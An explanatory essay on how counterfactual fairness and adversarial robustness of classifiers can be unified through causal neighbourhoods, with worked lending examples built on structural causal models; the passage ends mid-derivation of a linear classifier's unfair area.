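# Counterfactual fairness and adversarial robustness: requiring the same answer throughout a causal neighbourhood

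## What do counterfactual fairness and adversarial robustness each ask of a classifier?

A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded features of a case and returns one of a few answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. It is counterfactually fair if it would give a person the same answer had their sex, race or other protected attribute been different, and had everything that attribute affects changed accordingly. It is adversarially robust if small changes to the input don't change its answer, even when they are chosen to fool it.

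Counterfactual fairness comes from work on discrimination in lending, hiring and policing, and adversarial robustness mostly from image recognition. For some years the two were studied largely separately. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) combined them in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, training classifiers to give the same answer across a set of inputs. The set contains both slightly changed versions of a person's data and counterfactual versions of the person, so building it requires a causal model.

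### Causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each feature. Each equation computes its feature from the feature's direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence the listed causes leave out. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, use a toy model that would suit a lender. It has three features, gender G (1 for men, 0 for women), education E and income I:

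G = U₁, E = G + U₂, I = G + 2E + U₃

The U's are the noise terms. U₂ and U₃ average zero across the population, and the paper describes them as intrinsic talents for academic and income achievement. Being a man adds one unit of education and three units of income, one directly and two through education. So men average 1 on education and 3 on income, while women average 0 on both. The units and coefficients are invented, but the arithmetic is the same in a serious model.

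An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an agent outside the system forcing a value on a variable, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. Setting G to 0 changes education and income too, because their equations still take G as an input.

A counterfactual is the result of an intervention for a particular person. Computing it takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. The person might be, for example, a male applicant with education 1 and income 1.

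1. Infer his noise terms from his features. U₂ = 1 − 1 = 0, and U₃ = 1 − 1 − 2 × 1 = −2.
2. Set the attribute: G = 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same noise. E = 0 + 0 = 0, and I = 0 + 2 × 0 − 2 = −2.

The woman with education 0 and income −2 is his counterfactual twin. Both have the average education for their sex and earn two units less than the average for their sex. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses the name "S-twin" for a loan applicant recomputed in this way. A real woman with education 1 and income 1 has the same figures as he does, but she is not his twin in this model because her noise terms, 1 and −1, differ from his.

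People disagree about whether it makes sense to intervene on sex or race at all. Kusner and colleagues treat such an intervention as shorthand for a bundle of more specific ones, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. They point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications and so intervene on perceived race.

### Counterfactual fairness

Write S for the protected attribute, X for the other features, and Ŷ(s) for the classifier's answer after an intervention sets S to s. Kusner and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s,

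P(Ŷ(s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every answer y and every value s′ that the attribute can take. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person, and only the intervention differs.

The definition uses probabilities because features do not always determine the noise. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. In one of their models, an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, affects both test scores and grades. Many levels of knowledge fit the same record, so the first step returns a distribution rather than a single value. Their other model gives each score its own additive error, which can be found by subtracting the predicted score from the actual one. Predictions of first-year grades based on those errors were slightly more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.918 against 0.929 for the knowledge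 model. A model that used all the features, including race and sex, reached 0.873.

When the noise is exactly recoverable, the definition becomes much simpler. Suppose that only one set of noise values is compatible with (x, s), and let h be the classifier. Setting S to the value it already has gives back x, so the left-hand side puts probability 1 on the answer h(x, s). Setting S to s′ gives exactly one twin, x′, so the right-hand side puts probability 1 on h(x′, s′). The two distributions are equal only if the two answers are:

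h(x, s) = h(x′, s′)

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove this as a lemma for an attribute with two values, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) has the same result for attributes with more than two. Additive noise always qualifies. A yes-or-no feature driven by continuous noise does not, since many noise values produce the same "yes". The person then has a range of possible twins, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* proves that all of them must get the same answer as the person, except on a set of probability zero.

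*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) keeps an inferred background variable but redraws the noise instead of holding it fixed. It treats the noise as outside disturbances that could have gone differently, such as a neighbour distracting a student from homework. A twin is then no longer a single point, and fairness means equal distributions of answers. The rest of this argument requires the stricter version, with the same noise and one twin for each value of the attribute.

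Suppose the lender ignores gender and approves anyone with an income of at least 0. It approves the man, whose income is 1, but would refuse his twin, whose income is −2. So leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, does not ensure counterfactual fairness. Now suppose the lender decides on I − G − 2E. This formula uses gender, yet it gives −2 for both of them because it equals the noise term U₃. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, regressing on colour and race together amounts to regressing on aggressiveness, and is counterfactually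 fair.

When a classifier returns a score, a fairness requirement usually has to tolerate small differences between a person's score and their twin's. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) imagine a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, where income is 0.5 plus noise, with another 0.2 for locals. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9 and a predicted fraud probability of 0.2. His noise term is 0.2, so his immigrant twin, with the same noise term, earns 0.7 and should get a similarly low score. The 2023 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues has a looser version for whole populations, in which the largest gap between each person's score and any twin's, averaged over everyone, must be at most ε. This average can be small even when a few people have very large gaps.

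### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the older idea that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and it needs no causal model. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d between people, small for those who are alike in what matters for the decision. Their classifier M returns a probability for each outcome, and it is fair if

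D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′,

where D is a distance between probability distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output may not move faster than the input. (Later authors often put a constant L in front of d.) If D is the usual total variation distance and the only outcomes are approval and refusal, two applicants at distance 0.05 may have approval probabilities at most 0.05 apart.

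The requirement then depends on the choice of distance d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply d, and want it to be public and open to debate. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use two thresholds in place of the sliding bound:

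if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ

Here f is the model, and for yes-or-no decisions δ is 0, so people who are close must get the same answer. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) gives the same condition but swaps the letters, using δ for the inputs and ε for the outputs.

John and colleagues measure closeness feature by feature, with a separate threshold for each group of features. Setting no limit for the protected attribute and a threshold of zero for everything else reproduces a check popular with software testers, who change only that attribute and see whether the answer changes. They call this check a simplified form of counterfactual fairness, but it leaves out the attribute's causal effect on other features. The lender that approves on income alone passes the check for every applicant because it never uses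 gender, yet it still treats the man and his twin differently.

The condition also covers every pair of valid inputs, so John and colleagues call it global robustness. Most robustness verification is local and checks only the area around one given input. The global condition is severe for yes-or-no rules. If approval depends on a continuous feature, and the condition's threshold for that feature is above zero, then two people just either side of the approval cut-off can violate the condition by getting different answers.

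### Adversarial robustness

The problem became famous when researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) specify which alterations an attacker may make to each input x. These alterations give a set B(x) of inputs that the attacker may put in x's place. In their experiments, B(x) contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. A classifier h is robust at x if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in B(x).

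Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number for how badly the classifier does on input x when the true label is y. Mądry and colleagues train on the worst case instead:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in B(x) ]

The inner maximum is an attack that searches the permitted set for the version of x on which the current classifier does worst. The outer minimum trains the classifier against that attack. If the whole expression is close to zero, permitted changes can almost never make the classifier err on inputs like those in the data.

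The label y in that formula is the true one, so the objective penalises a wrong answer even when the answer is the same throughout the set. Fairness conditions have no such penalty. A lender that refuses everybody is counterfactually fair. It also satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any distance, as Dwork and colleagues note of every rule that treats all people identically. Its answer never changes within B(x), but its loss is high on each applicant who would have repaid. So a low worst-case loss implies a constant answer within B(x), but the converse does not hold.

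### The form they share

In their 2025 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues compare two training objectives that differ only in the set over which the inner maximum is taken. In the first, the set contains the inputs within a small distance of the person. In the second, it contains the person's twins, one for each value of the protected attribute, and the label remains the person's own.

*fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for individual fairness that compares gradients, and its appendix writes robustness, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness in nearly identical notation. The printed formulas join "the inputs are close" and "the outputs are close" with "and", but the definitions need "if … then". With that correction, all three conditions require the same answer, or the same within a tolerance, for every input in some set around a given person.

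What differs is the set. For the man with education 1 and income 1, with small changes capped at 0.1 per feature, the sets are these:

| Condition | Inputs that must get his answer |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Men with education and income both between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Flipping the attribute only | The woman with education 1 and income 1 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The woman with education 0 and income −2 |
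| Individual fairness, threshold form | Everyone within ε of him under the chosen distance |

Castiglione and colleagues warn against treating the tests as interchangeable. They write that robustness tests check for weakness against abnormal inputs, while fairness tests check for sensitivity to the protected attribute. Their formula for counterfactual fairness also limits how far the attribute can move, not how far the features can. If gender is recorded as 0 or 1, any limit below 1 would leave the man with no counterfactual twin for comparison.

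Only the last row of the table can still change, because we haven't yet chosen a distance. In the recorded features, the man's twin differs from him by one unit of education and three of income, which is much too far to count as a small change. A single set can include both the twin and the small changes only if the distance we choose treats the twin as near.

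## How can one neighbourhood express both requirements?

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the source of the lender's model, Ehyaei and colleagues try comparing two applicants by adding up the differences in their recorded features, |e − e′| + |i − i′| for education e and income i. They treat two people as similar if the total is less than 0.1. By this measure, the man with education 1 and income 1 is 4 units from his twin, who has education 0 and income −2, but at distance zero from the woman with the same education and income as him, who is not his twin.

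A small change can also exceed the limit when it affects other features. Suppose the man had a little more talent for education, so that U₂ were 0.05 higher. His education would be 1.05 and his income 1.1, because each unit of education adds two units of income. The total difference would be 0.15, which is over the limit. If education had no effect on income, the total difference would be only 0.05.

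Raising the limit to 4 units would include the twin, but it would also include a man with education 1 and income −3. U₃ has a standard deviation of 1 in this model, and that man's U₃ is four standard deviations below the first man's.

### Comparing people by their noise terms

With a causal model, we can compare people by their noise terms instead. The man and his twin both have U₂ = 0 and U₃ = −2. If we add up the differences in these two terms, the twin is at distance 0 from him and the man with slightly more talent is at 0.05. The woman with the same recorded figures is at 2, and the man with income −3 is still at 4.

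Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, had already measured small changes this way, though without a protected attribute. Their example has two features, income and savings:

X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁ + U₂

They shift the two noise terms by δ₁ and δ₂, keep the size of the shift, √(δ₁² + δ₂²), within a limit, and recompute the features. Income moves by δ₁ and savings by δ₁ + δ₂. With a limit of 0.1, someone with 0.1 more of both income and savings is inside the neighbourhood because only δ₁ has changed, although the straight-line distance in the recorded features is 0.14. Someone with 0.07 more income and 0.07 less savings is outside, although the straight-line distance is just under 0.1. Savings can fall that much while income rises only if δ₂ is −0.14, which brings the size of the shift to 0.16.

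On a plot of income against savings, the usual circle around a person becomes a slanted ellipse that extends further towards people who have more of both or less of both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the ellipse is more informative about who is similar, because under the causal model income is unlikely to rise while savings fall.

Adding δ to a feature's equation is the same as adding δ to its noise term when the noise is additive, but not in other models. For example, if a feature equals its cause multiplied by its noise, adding 0.1 to the noise changes the feature by a tenth of the cause's value, which may be large or small. In *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a small change as a change to the noise term.

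They also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which lets them choose a distance for each term separately and then combine the results. The assumption fails if the model leaves out a common cause. For example, family wealth might raise both education and income. Its effect would then appear in both noise terms, and the distance would count one difference between two people twice.

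### Why noise terms alone are not enough

Gender has no causes in the lender's model, so its value is simply its noise term. Other protected attributes do have causes. Marital status, for instance, depends partly on age. Ehyaei and colleagues show with a very small model what can then go wrong:

V₁ = 2(U₁ − 0.5), V₂ = V₁ × U₂

U₁ and U₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so V₁ is either −1 or 1. The protected attribute, V₂, can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose a person has V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1. Setting V₂ to −1 doesn't change its cause, V₁, so one of this person's twins has V₁ = 1 and V₂ = −1. But V₁ = 1 requires U₁ = 1, and V₂ then equals U₂, which is never −1, so no combination of noise values produces this twin. The twin therefore has no location in the space of noise terms, and we cannot measure its distance from the person.

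The solution is a mixed space, which the papers call the semi-latent space. It has one coordinate for each feature:

- for a protected attribute, the observed value
- for any other feature, the noise term

In the small model, the mixed space has coordinates U₁ and V₂, with the person at (1, 1) and the twin at (1, −1). To convert a point back to the recorded features, we take the protected attribute as given and compute the other features from the equations, causes before effects. To find a twin, we only need to overwrite the protected coordinate and convert back.

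In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Ehyaei and colleagues describe the same step as a change to the causal model. They remove the influence of other features on the protected attribute and let it vary independently, with the same frequencies as in the population. They point out that the altered model can generate people whom the original model cannot. A classifier that has to treat twins alike must therefore also classify someone like (1, −1), who could not appear in its training data.

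None of this matters for the lender, because the mixed space is the same as the noise space when the protected attribute has no causes. In their 2023 paper on causal adversarial perturbations, Ehyaei and colleagues add that the noise terms also suffice when every feature is continuous, where suitable noise can usually produce any value of the attribute.

### Putting twins at distance zero

We still need a distance for the protected coordinate. Suppose we code the attribute as 0 or 1 and use the ordinary difference, so that twins are 1 apart. A neighbourhood with a radius below 1 then contains no twins. A larger radius includes them, but allows less change in noise around the twin than around the original person. If we combine the coordinates as in Pythagoras's theorem, someone at distance a in the protected attribute can differ in noise by at most √(Δ² − a²), where Δ is the radius. With Δ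 = 1.25, the neighbourhood would include noise changes of up to 1.25 around the person, but only up to 0.75 around the twin.

Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, set the distance between any two values of the protected attribute to zero. This distance is a pseudometric, which is like a metric except that it can be zero between two different points. It is still zero from any point to itself, the same in both directions, and subject to the triangle inequality, so going through a third point is never shorter.

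They also define a weaker form, partial protection, in which at least two different values are at distance zero but others need not be. For example, a lender might have to treat marriage and civil partnership as equivalent but could still distinguish both from being single.

With the protected coordinate contributing nothing, the causal fair distance between two people v and v′ depends only on the noise terms of their unprotected features. The Euclidean version is

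d(v, v′) = √[ sum of (uⱼ − uⱼ′)² over the unprotected features j ]

The sum of absolute differences that we used for the lender is another version. Both follow from a more general result. In *Bridging Causality*, Ehyaei and colleagues start from two properties that a fair distance ought to have:

- It is zero between a person and their twins, and only then.
- It varies continuously with the unprotected noise terms, so a small enough change in noise gives a small distance.

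They prove that any distance with these properties depends on the unprotected noise terms alone. Let t be a twin of v, and let w be anybody else. By the triangle inequality, d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) + d(t, w) = d(t, w), because d(v, t) is zero. The same argument shows that d(t, w) ≤ d(v, w), so the two distances are equal, and swapping a person for a twin never changes a distance. We can therefore swap any two people for twins who share one value of the protected attribute, and these twins can differ only in their unprotected noise.

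The definition that Ehyaei and colleagues give in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* leaves out the words "and only then", so a function that returns zero for every pair of people would satisfy it. Everyone would then be in everyone else's neighbourhood, and a classifier would pass only if it gave the whole population the same answer.

The result doesn't settle how to combine the noise terms or how much weight to give each, such as whether a unit of academic talent should count as much as a unit of earning talent. Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the entire distance. Here the regulator only has to weigh the noise terms against one another, but somebody has to supply a causal model first, and that may be no easier.

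### The neighbourhood of one person

The causal neighbourhood of a person v is everybody within a chosen causal fair distance, the radius Δ:

B(v) = { v′ : d(v, v′) ≤ Δ }

Ehyaei and colleagues call this set a causal adversarial perturbation in their 2023 paper. They illustrate it with a model that has one protected attribute, S, and two other features:

S = 0 or 1, X₁ = 2S + U₁, X₂ = S − X₁ + U₂

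S takes each value half the time, and U₁ and U₂ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving S from 0 to 1 raises X₁ by 2. It raises X₂ by 1 directly and lowers it by 2 through X₁, so X₂ falls by 1 overall.

Suppose a person has S = 0, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 0.2. Solving the equations for the noise gives U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.2 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.7. The twin has S = 1 and the same noise, so X₁ = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and X₂ = 1 − 2.5 + 0.7 = −0.8. The table compares this person with the twin and three others, using Euclidean distance in the last two columns.

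| | S | X₁ | X₂ | U₁ | U₂ | Distance in X₁ and X₂ | Causal fair distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Their twin | 1 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Someone close to the person | 0 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Someone close to the twin | 1 | 2.56 | −0.78 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2.28 | 0.1 |
| Same X₁ and X₂, other value of S | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 2.24 |

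With a radius of 0.1, the neighbourhood includes the first four rows and excludes the last. The twin is 2.24 away in the recorded features but at zero in the causal fair distance. The person in the last row has identical figures, so is at zero in the recorded features, but is 2.24 away in the causal fair distance.

The table also suggests the general shape. The neighbourhood consists of one small ball around the person and another around the twin. Write v_s for the twin whose protected attribute is s, counting the person as their own twin for the value they already have. Let B⁺(v_s) be the set we get from v_s by holding the attribute at s and changing the unprotected noise by at most Δ. Then

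B(v) = the union of B⁺(v_s) over all values s

This is because anyone in the neighbourhood has some protected value s, and their unprotected noise is within Δ of v's noise, which is also v_s's noise. They are therefore v_s with a small change in noise, so they belong to B⁺(v_s). The reverse holds because the distance from v to v_s is zero, which leaves the whole radius for the change in noise. Twins also have the same neighbourhood, since everyone else is equally far from both.

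When the radius is zero, the neighbourhood consists of the people whose unprotected noise is identical to v's. They can differ from v only in the protected attribute and its effects, so the neighbourhood is exactly the set of twins. Ehyaei and colleagues prove this in *Bridging Causality* for any distance with their two properties. The "only then" in the first property excludes everyone else.

Requiring the same answer throughout the neighbourhood covers both earlier requirements. At radius zero, it reduces to counterfactual fairness. If we keep only the ball around the person and drop those around the other twins, it reduces to adversarial robustness, with the size of a change measured in noise.

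### What the neighbourhood looks like in other models

In the two-feature model, the balls around the person and the twin are ellipses of the same size and shape. Because the equations are linear, a change of δ₁ in U₁ and δ₂ in U₂ moves X₁ by δ₁ and X₂ by δ₂ − δ₁, whatever the value of S. Ehyaei and colleagues also use a nonlinear version, in which X₁ = 2S² + U₁ and X₂ = S − X₁² + U₂. Take someone with S = 0 and X₁ = 0.5, whose twin has X₁ = 2.5, and raise U₁ by 0.1 for both. The person's X₂ falls by 0.11 and the twin's falls by 0.51. The causal fair distance counts these changes as equally small because the noise changed equally, but the twin's features, which are the classifier's inputs, change much more.

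A protected attribute can be continuous, as age is. A person then has a twin for every value of the attribute, and the twins lie along a line or curve. For a linear model, Ehyaei and colleagues draw the neighbourhood as a cylinder around that line.

Other categorical features can also change within the neighbourhood if the radius is large enough. Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant owns a home, and the distance between owning and not owning is 1. If the radius is below 1, everyone in the neighbourhood has the same home-ownership status as the applicant. Above 1, the neighbourhood includes some people who differ, and the rest of the radius is available for changes in their other noise terms. In the 2023 paper on causal adversarial perturbations, Ehyaei and colleagues let only continuous features vary within the small balls, so their union result holds only for radii too small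 to change any other category. In *Bridging Causality* they let every unprotected feature vary within the small balls, which removes the limit on the radius.

The robustness part of the neighbourhood also differs from the usual set of small changes, because it limits changes to the noise terms rather than to the recorded features. If each noise term can change by at most 0.1, the neighbourhood of the man with education 1 and income 1 includes a man with education 1.1 and income 1.3, since the extra education raises income by 0.2 and the income noise can add another 0.1. It excludes a man with education 1.1 and income 0.9, because his income noise, U₃, is 0.3 lower. A cap of 0.1 on the recorded features would instead exclude the first of these men and include the second, so a classifier could be constant on one set and not on the other. The cap on the noise would have to rise to 0.3 to include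 every combination that a cap of 0.1 on the recorded features allows.

The right set depends on where the changes come from. If we ask how the man's record would look had he been slightly better at school, his income should change with his education. A typing error in the education field or a false claim to a qualification wouldn't raise his income. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want their neighbourhood to cover errors and manipulation as well as real changes in circumstances, but the usual set seems a better fit for the first two.

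### From advice for refused applicants to classifiers

The idea of using one ball for both requirements came from work on algorithmic recourse, which means telling people who were refused what they could change to get a better decision. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues imagine a bank that promises a loan to someone if they increase their savings by a given amount. By the time the person has saved the money, their working hours have fallen slightly, and the classifier still predicts that they will default. The bank must either break its promise or lend to someone it expects to default.

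Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the causal model and on how effort is measured, the successful advice that requires the least effort always fails for somebody in the neighbourhood, however small the neighbourhood is. Such advice takes the applicant only just far enough to be approved, which leaves no margin for error. The researchers propose giving only advice that would work for everyone in the neighbourhood.

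Ehyaei and colleagues added fairness to this problem in a paper posted in February 2023. They wanted getting approved to take the same effort for a person and their twin, and found that robust advice doesn't achieve this. In a linear model with a linear classifier, requiring a safety margin adds the same amount of effort for both, so the gap between them doesn't change. They proposed advice that would work throughout the small balls around all the twins. Twins share this set, so they need the same effort. Because the distance between protected values is zero, the set can be described as a single ball.

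They tested this in simulations with a binary protected attribute and two continuous features, and measured the largest difference in cost between twins as a fraction of the average cost. For one logistic regression in a linear model, the figure was 0.70 for ordinary advice, 0.52 for robust advice and 0 for advice based on the shared set. The shared set also gave 0 in every other simulation. This confirms that the method does what its definition requires, but it isn't independent evidence for the method.

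This first version had no mixed space. Adding a small amount to a category makes no sense, so Ehyaei and colleagues set the categorical features to particular values and shifted the continuous ones. But setting a feature's value cuts it off from its causes. If a model recorded type of job as a category, a change of sex could no longer affect it, and the counterfactual would leave out part of the effect that counterfactual fairness is about.

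Ehyaei and colleagues introduced the mixed space in their 2024 AAAI paper on causal adversarial perturbations. Only the protected attribute has to keep its observed value in this space, and other categorical variables can respond to it. They also shifted their focus from advice to the classifier itself, and required it to give the same answer throughout the ball. They still assumed additive noise.

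*Bridging Causality*, by Ehyaei and colleagues, followed as a preprint in February 2024 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It introduced the two defining properties and a way to learn the distance from examples when the causal model is unknown. It presents the distance as applicable to any structural causal model, which is slightly too broad. The preprint's formula for converting back from the mixed space still adds the noise at the end, which is correct only for additive models, but this is easy to fix by using each feature's full equation. A harder limitation is that the distance compares noise terms, so each person's features must determine their noise. When they don't, as with a yes-or-no feature driven by continuous noise, a person has no single causal fair distance from anyone.

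## Does robustness imply counterfactual fairness, or the reverse?

In general, neither implies the other. A classifier can give the same answer after every small change in the recorded features and still treat twins differently, or it can treat all twins alike and still be sensitive to a tiny change. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout every causal neighbourhood has both properties. Ehyaei and colleagues state this as Proposition 2 of their AAAI paper on causal adversarial perturbations.

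### Why a constant neighbourhood gives both properties

The AAAI paper uses Dwork and colleagues' sliding bound with the causal fair distance, so the outputs for two people may be no further apart than the people themselves. Counterfactual twins are at distance zero, so they must get the same output, which is counterfactual fairness. The bound also gives robustness. The people who share a person v's value of the protected attribute are those whom a change in v's noise terms can produce, and the bound limits how far their outputs can be from v's.

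The argument is even simpler for yes-or-no answers and a fixed radius Δ. The neighbourhood of v includes both v's twins and the small ball around v, so an answer that is constant throughout the neighbourhood is the same for v, its twins and every point in the ball.

Ehyaei and colleagues add that they could restate everything with the two-threshold form of individual fairness. For a classifier that returns a score, this would imply only approximate counterfactual fairness, because twins' scores could differ by up to the output threshold.

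In both versions, the robustness is to changes in the noise terms, not in the recorded features.

### Why neither property is enough alone

To show that a fair classifier can be brittle, Ehyaei and colleagues use a model in which the protected attribute S affects nothing. The other features are X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = X₁ + U₂, and the lender approves anyone with X₁ + X₂ above 5. Counterfactual twins have the same X₁ and X₂, so they get the same answer. The published proof stops there, but it is easy to show that the classifier is brittle. Someone with X₁ = 2.5 and X₂ = 2.49 just misses the cut-off, and would pass if U₂ were 0.02 higher.

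The paper calls the opposite case "straightforward" and gives no example. An example is a lender that approves everyone with S = 1 and refuses everyone with S = 0. Changing the other features by any amount never alters anyone's answer, but everyone's twin gets the opposite answer.

That lender discriminates openly, but the same thing can happen when a lender never looks at S. Take the two-feature model from before, with its normally distributed noise:

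X₁ = 2S + U₁, X₂ = S − X₁ + U₂

Suppose the lender approves anyone with X₁ + X₂ above 1. Adding the two equations gives X₁ + X₂ = S + U₂, so the score depends on S even though S doesn't appear in the approval rule.

The person with S = 0, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 0.2 scores 0.7, and the lender refuses. The twin, with X₁ = 2.5 and X₂ = −0.8, scores 1.7, and the lender approves. A change of size 0.05 in (X₁, X₂) can move a score by at most 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, so no such change would alter either answer.

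Twins get different answers whenever U₂ is between 0 and 1, which is true of about 34% of people. A change of size 0.05 in the recorded features can alter the answer only for people who score within 0.07 of the cut-off, about 4.5% of the population. The usual robustness test would therefore miss most of the unfairness.

Now suppose the lender approves anyone with X₁ + 2X₂ above 1. Substituting the equations gives

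X₁ + 2X₂ = 2S + U₁ − 2S − 2U₁ + 2U₂ = −U₁ + 2U₂

The score no longer depends on S, so twins always get the same answer. The person and the twin both score 0.9, just below the cut-off. But if U₁ were 0.02 lower and U₂ were 0.045 higher, a change of size 0.049, the score would be 1.01 and the lender would approve. With changes of up to 0.05 in the noise terms, about 3.6% of people are close enough to the cut-off for this to happen.

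### What happens when both properties hold

Counterfactual fairness and robustness together imply the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, provided that the answer is robust at every twin as well as at the person. Robustness keeps the answer constant on the small ball around each of them, and counterfactual fairness makes the answers at the centres of the balls agree.

Checking robustness only at the person isn't enough, because someone can be robust and get the same answer as their twin but still have a different answer somewhere in their neighbourhood. Under the lender's first rule, someone with S = 0 and U₂ = −0.03 scores −0.03 and their twin scores 0.97. The lender refuses both, and the person is far from the cut-off. But their neighbourhood also contains people close to the twin, and one with U₂ = 0.02 would score 1.02 and get a loan. About 1.6% of the population are in this position.

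Ehyaei and colleagues define the unfair area as the set of people whose neighbourhood contains a different answer. They use its probability to measure how often a classifier fails the requirement. For the lender's first rule and a radius of 0.05, the unfair area contains everyone with U₂ between −0.05 and 1.05, or about 37% of people, including the 34% whose twins get a different answer. For the second rule, it contains the 3.6% of people close to the cut-off.

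The AAAI paper reports a similar pattern in Adult, a dataset of US census records. A neural network trained in the ordinary way gave 18% of people a different answer from their twin, while only 4% were vulnerable to small changes. The unfair area was 21%.

### Three kinds of robustness

Much of the confusion about whether robustness implies fairness arises because people use "robustness" to mean robustness to any of three different sets of changes: small changes to the recorded features, a change to the protected attribute alone, or all the changes in the causal neighbourhood.

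The set of **small changes to the recorded features** contains a person's twin only if the two have similar records. In the two-feature model, everyone is 2.24 away from their twin. We could enlarge the radius to 2.24 and let S vary as well, but hardly any useful classifier would pass that test. Under the lender's first rule, for example, such changes could alter the answer for about 99% of people.

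**Changing only the protected attribute** gives the counterfactual twin only if that attribute causes no other feature. In *Bridging Causality*, Ehyaei and colleagues observe that earlier research often simplified counterfactuals in this way. The confusion persists in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), which defines counterfactual fairness as changing a person's group while keeping all unprotected attributes constant. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), by contrast, points out that gender also affects job opportunities.

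The simpler test can pass an unfair rule and fail a fair one. The first rule here is unfair but passes because it leaves out S, like the earlier lender that looked only at income. For a fair rule that fails, suppose the lender approves anyone with X₁ + X₂ − S above 1. This score equals U₂, so twins always get the same answer. But changing S from 0 to 1 while keeping X₁ and X₂ fixed lowers the score by 1, which turns some approvals into refusals.

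**The causal neighbourhood.** This contains the twins at every radius, including zero.

The table compares four rules in the two-feature model. Each percentage is the share of people for whom the answer can change.

| Approve if | Score in terms of S and noise | Changing S alone | Moving to the twin | Changing (X₁, X₂) by up to 0.05 | Unfair area, Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ > 1 | S + U₂ | 0% | 34% | 4.5% | 37% |
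| X₁ + 2X₂ > 1 | −U₁ + 2U₂ | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| X₁ + X₂ − S > 1 | U₂ | 24% | 0% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| S = 1 | S | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

None of these rules has an unfair area of zero. In this model, when the radius is positive, only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer could achieve that.

### The unfair area of a linear classifier

When the causal model and the classifier are both linear, we can find the unfair area exactly. Suppose S is 0 or 1 and has no causes, as in the two-feature model. Rewrite the lender's score in terms of S and the noise terms:

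score = τS + c₁U₁ + c₂U₂

Here τ is the total effect of S on the score, which is the change in the score when S goes from 0 to 1 and everything S affects changes accordingly. This effect includes any weight the classifier puts on S directly. For the rule X₁ + X₂ > 1, τ is 1 and the noise coefficients are 0 and 1. For X₁ + 2X₂ > 1, τ is 0 and the noise coefficients are −1 and 2.

Let r = c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ be the part of the score that comes from noise. The twin with S = 0 scores r and the twin with S = 1 scores r + τ. Suppose τ is at least zero. If the noise terms can change by up to Δ in Euclidean distance, r can rise or fall by at most Δ‖c‖, where ‖c‖ = √(c₁² + c₂²). So the scores in the neighbourhood run

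from r − Δ‖c‖ to r + τ + Δ‖c‖

The neighbourhood contains both answers if the lowest score fails the cut-off b and the highest passes it, which happens when

b − τ − Δ‖c‖ < r ≤ b + Δ‖c‖

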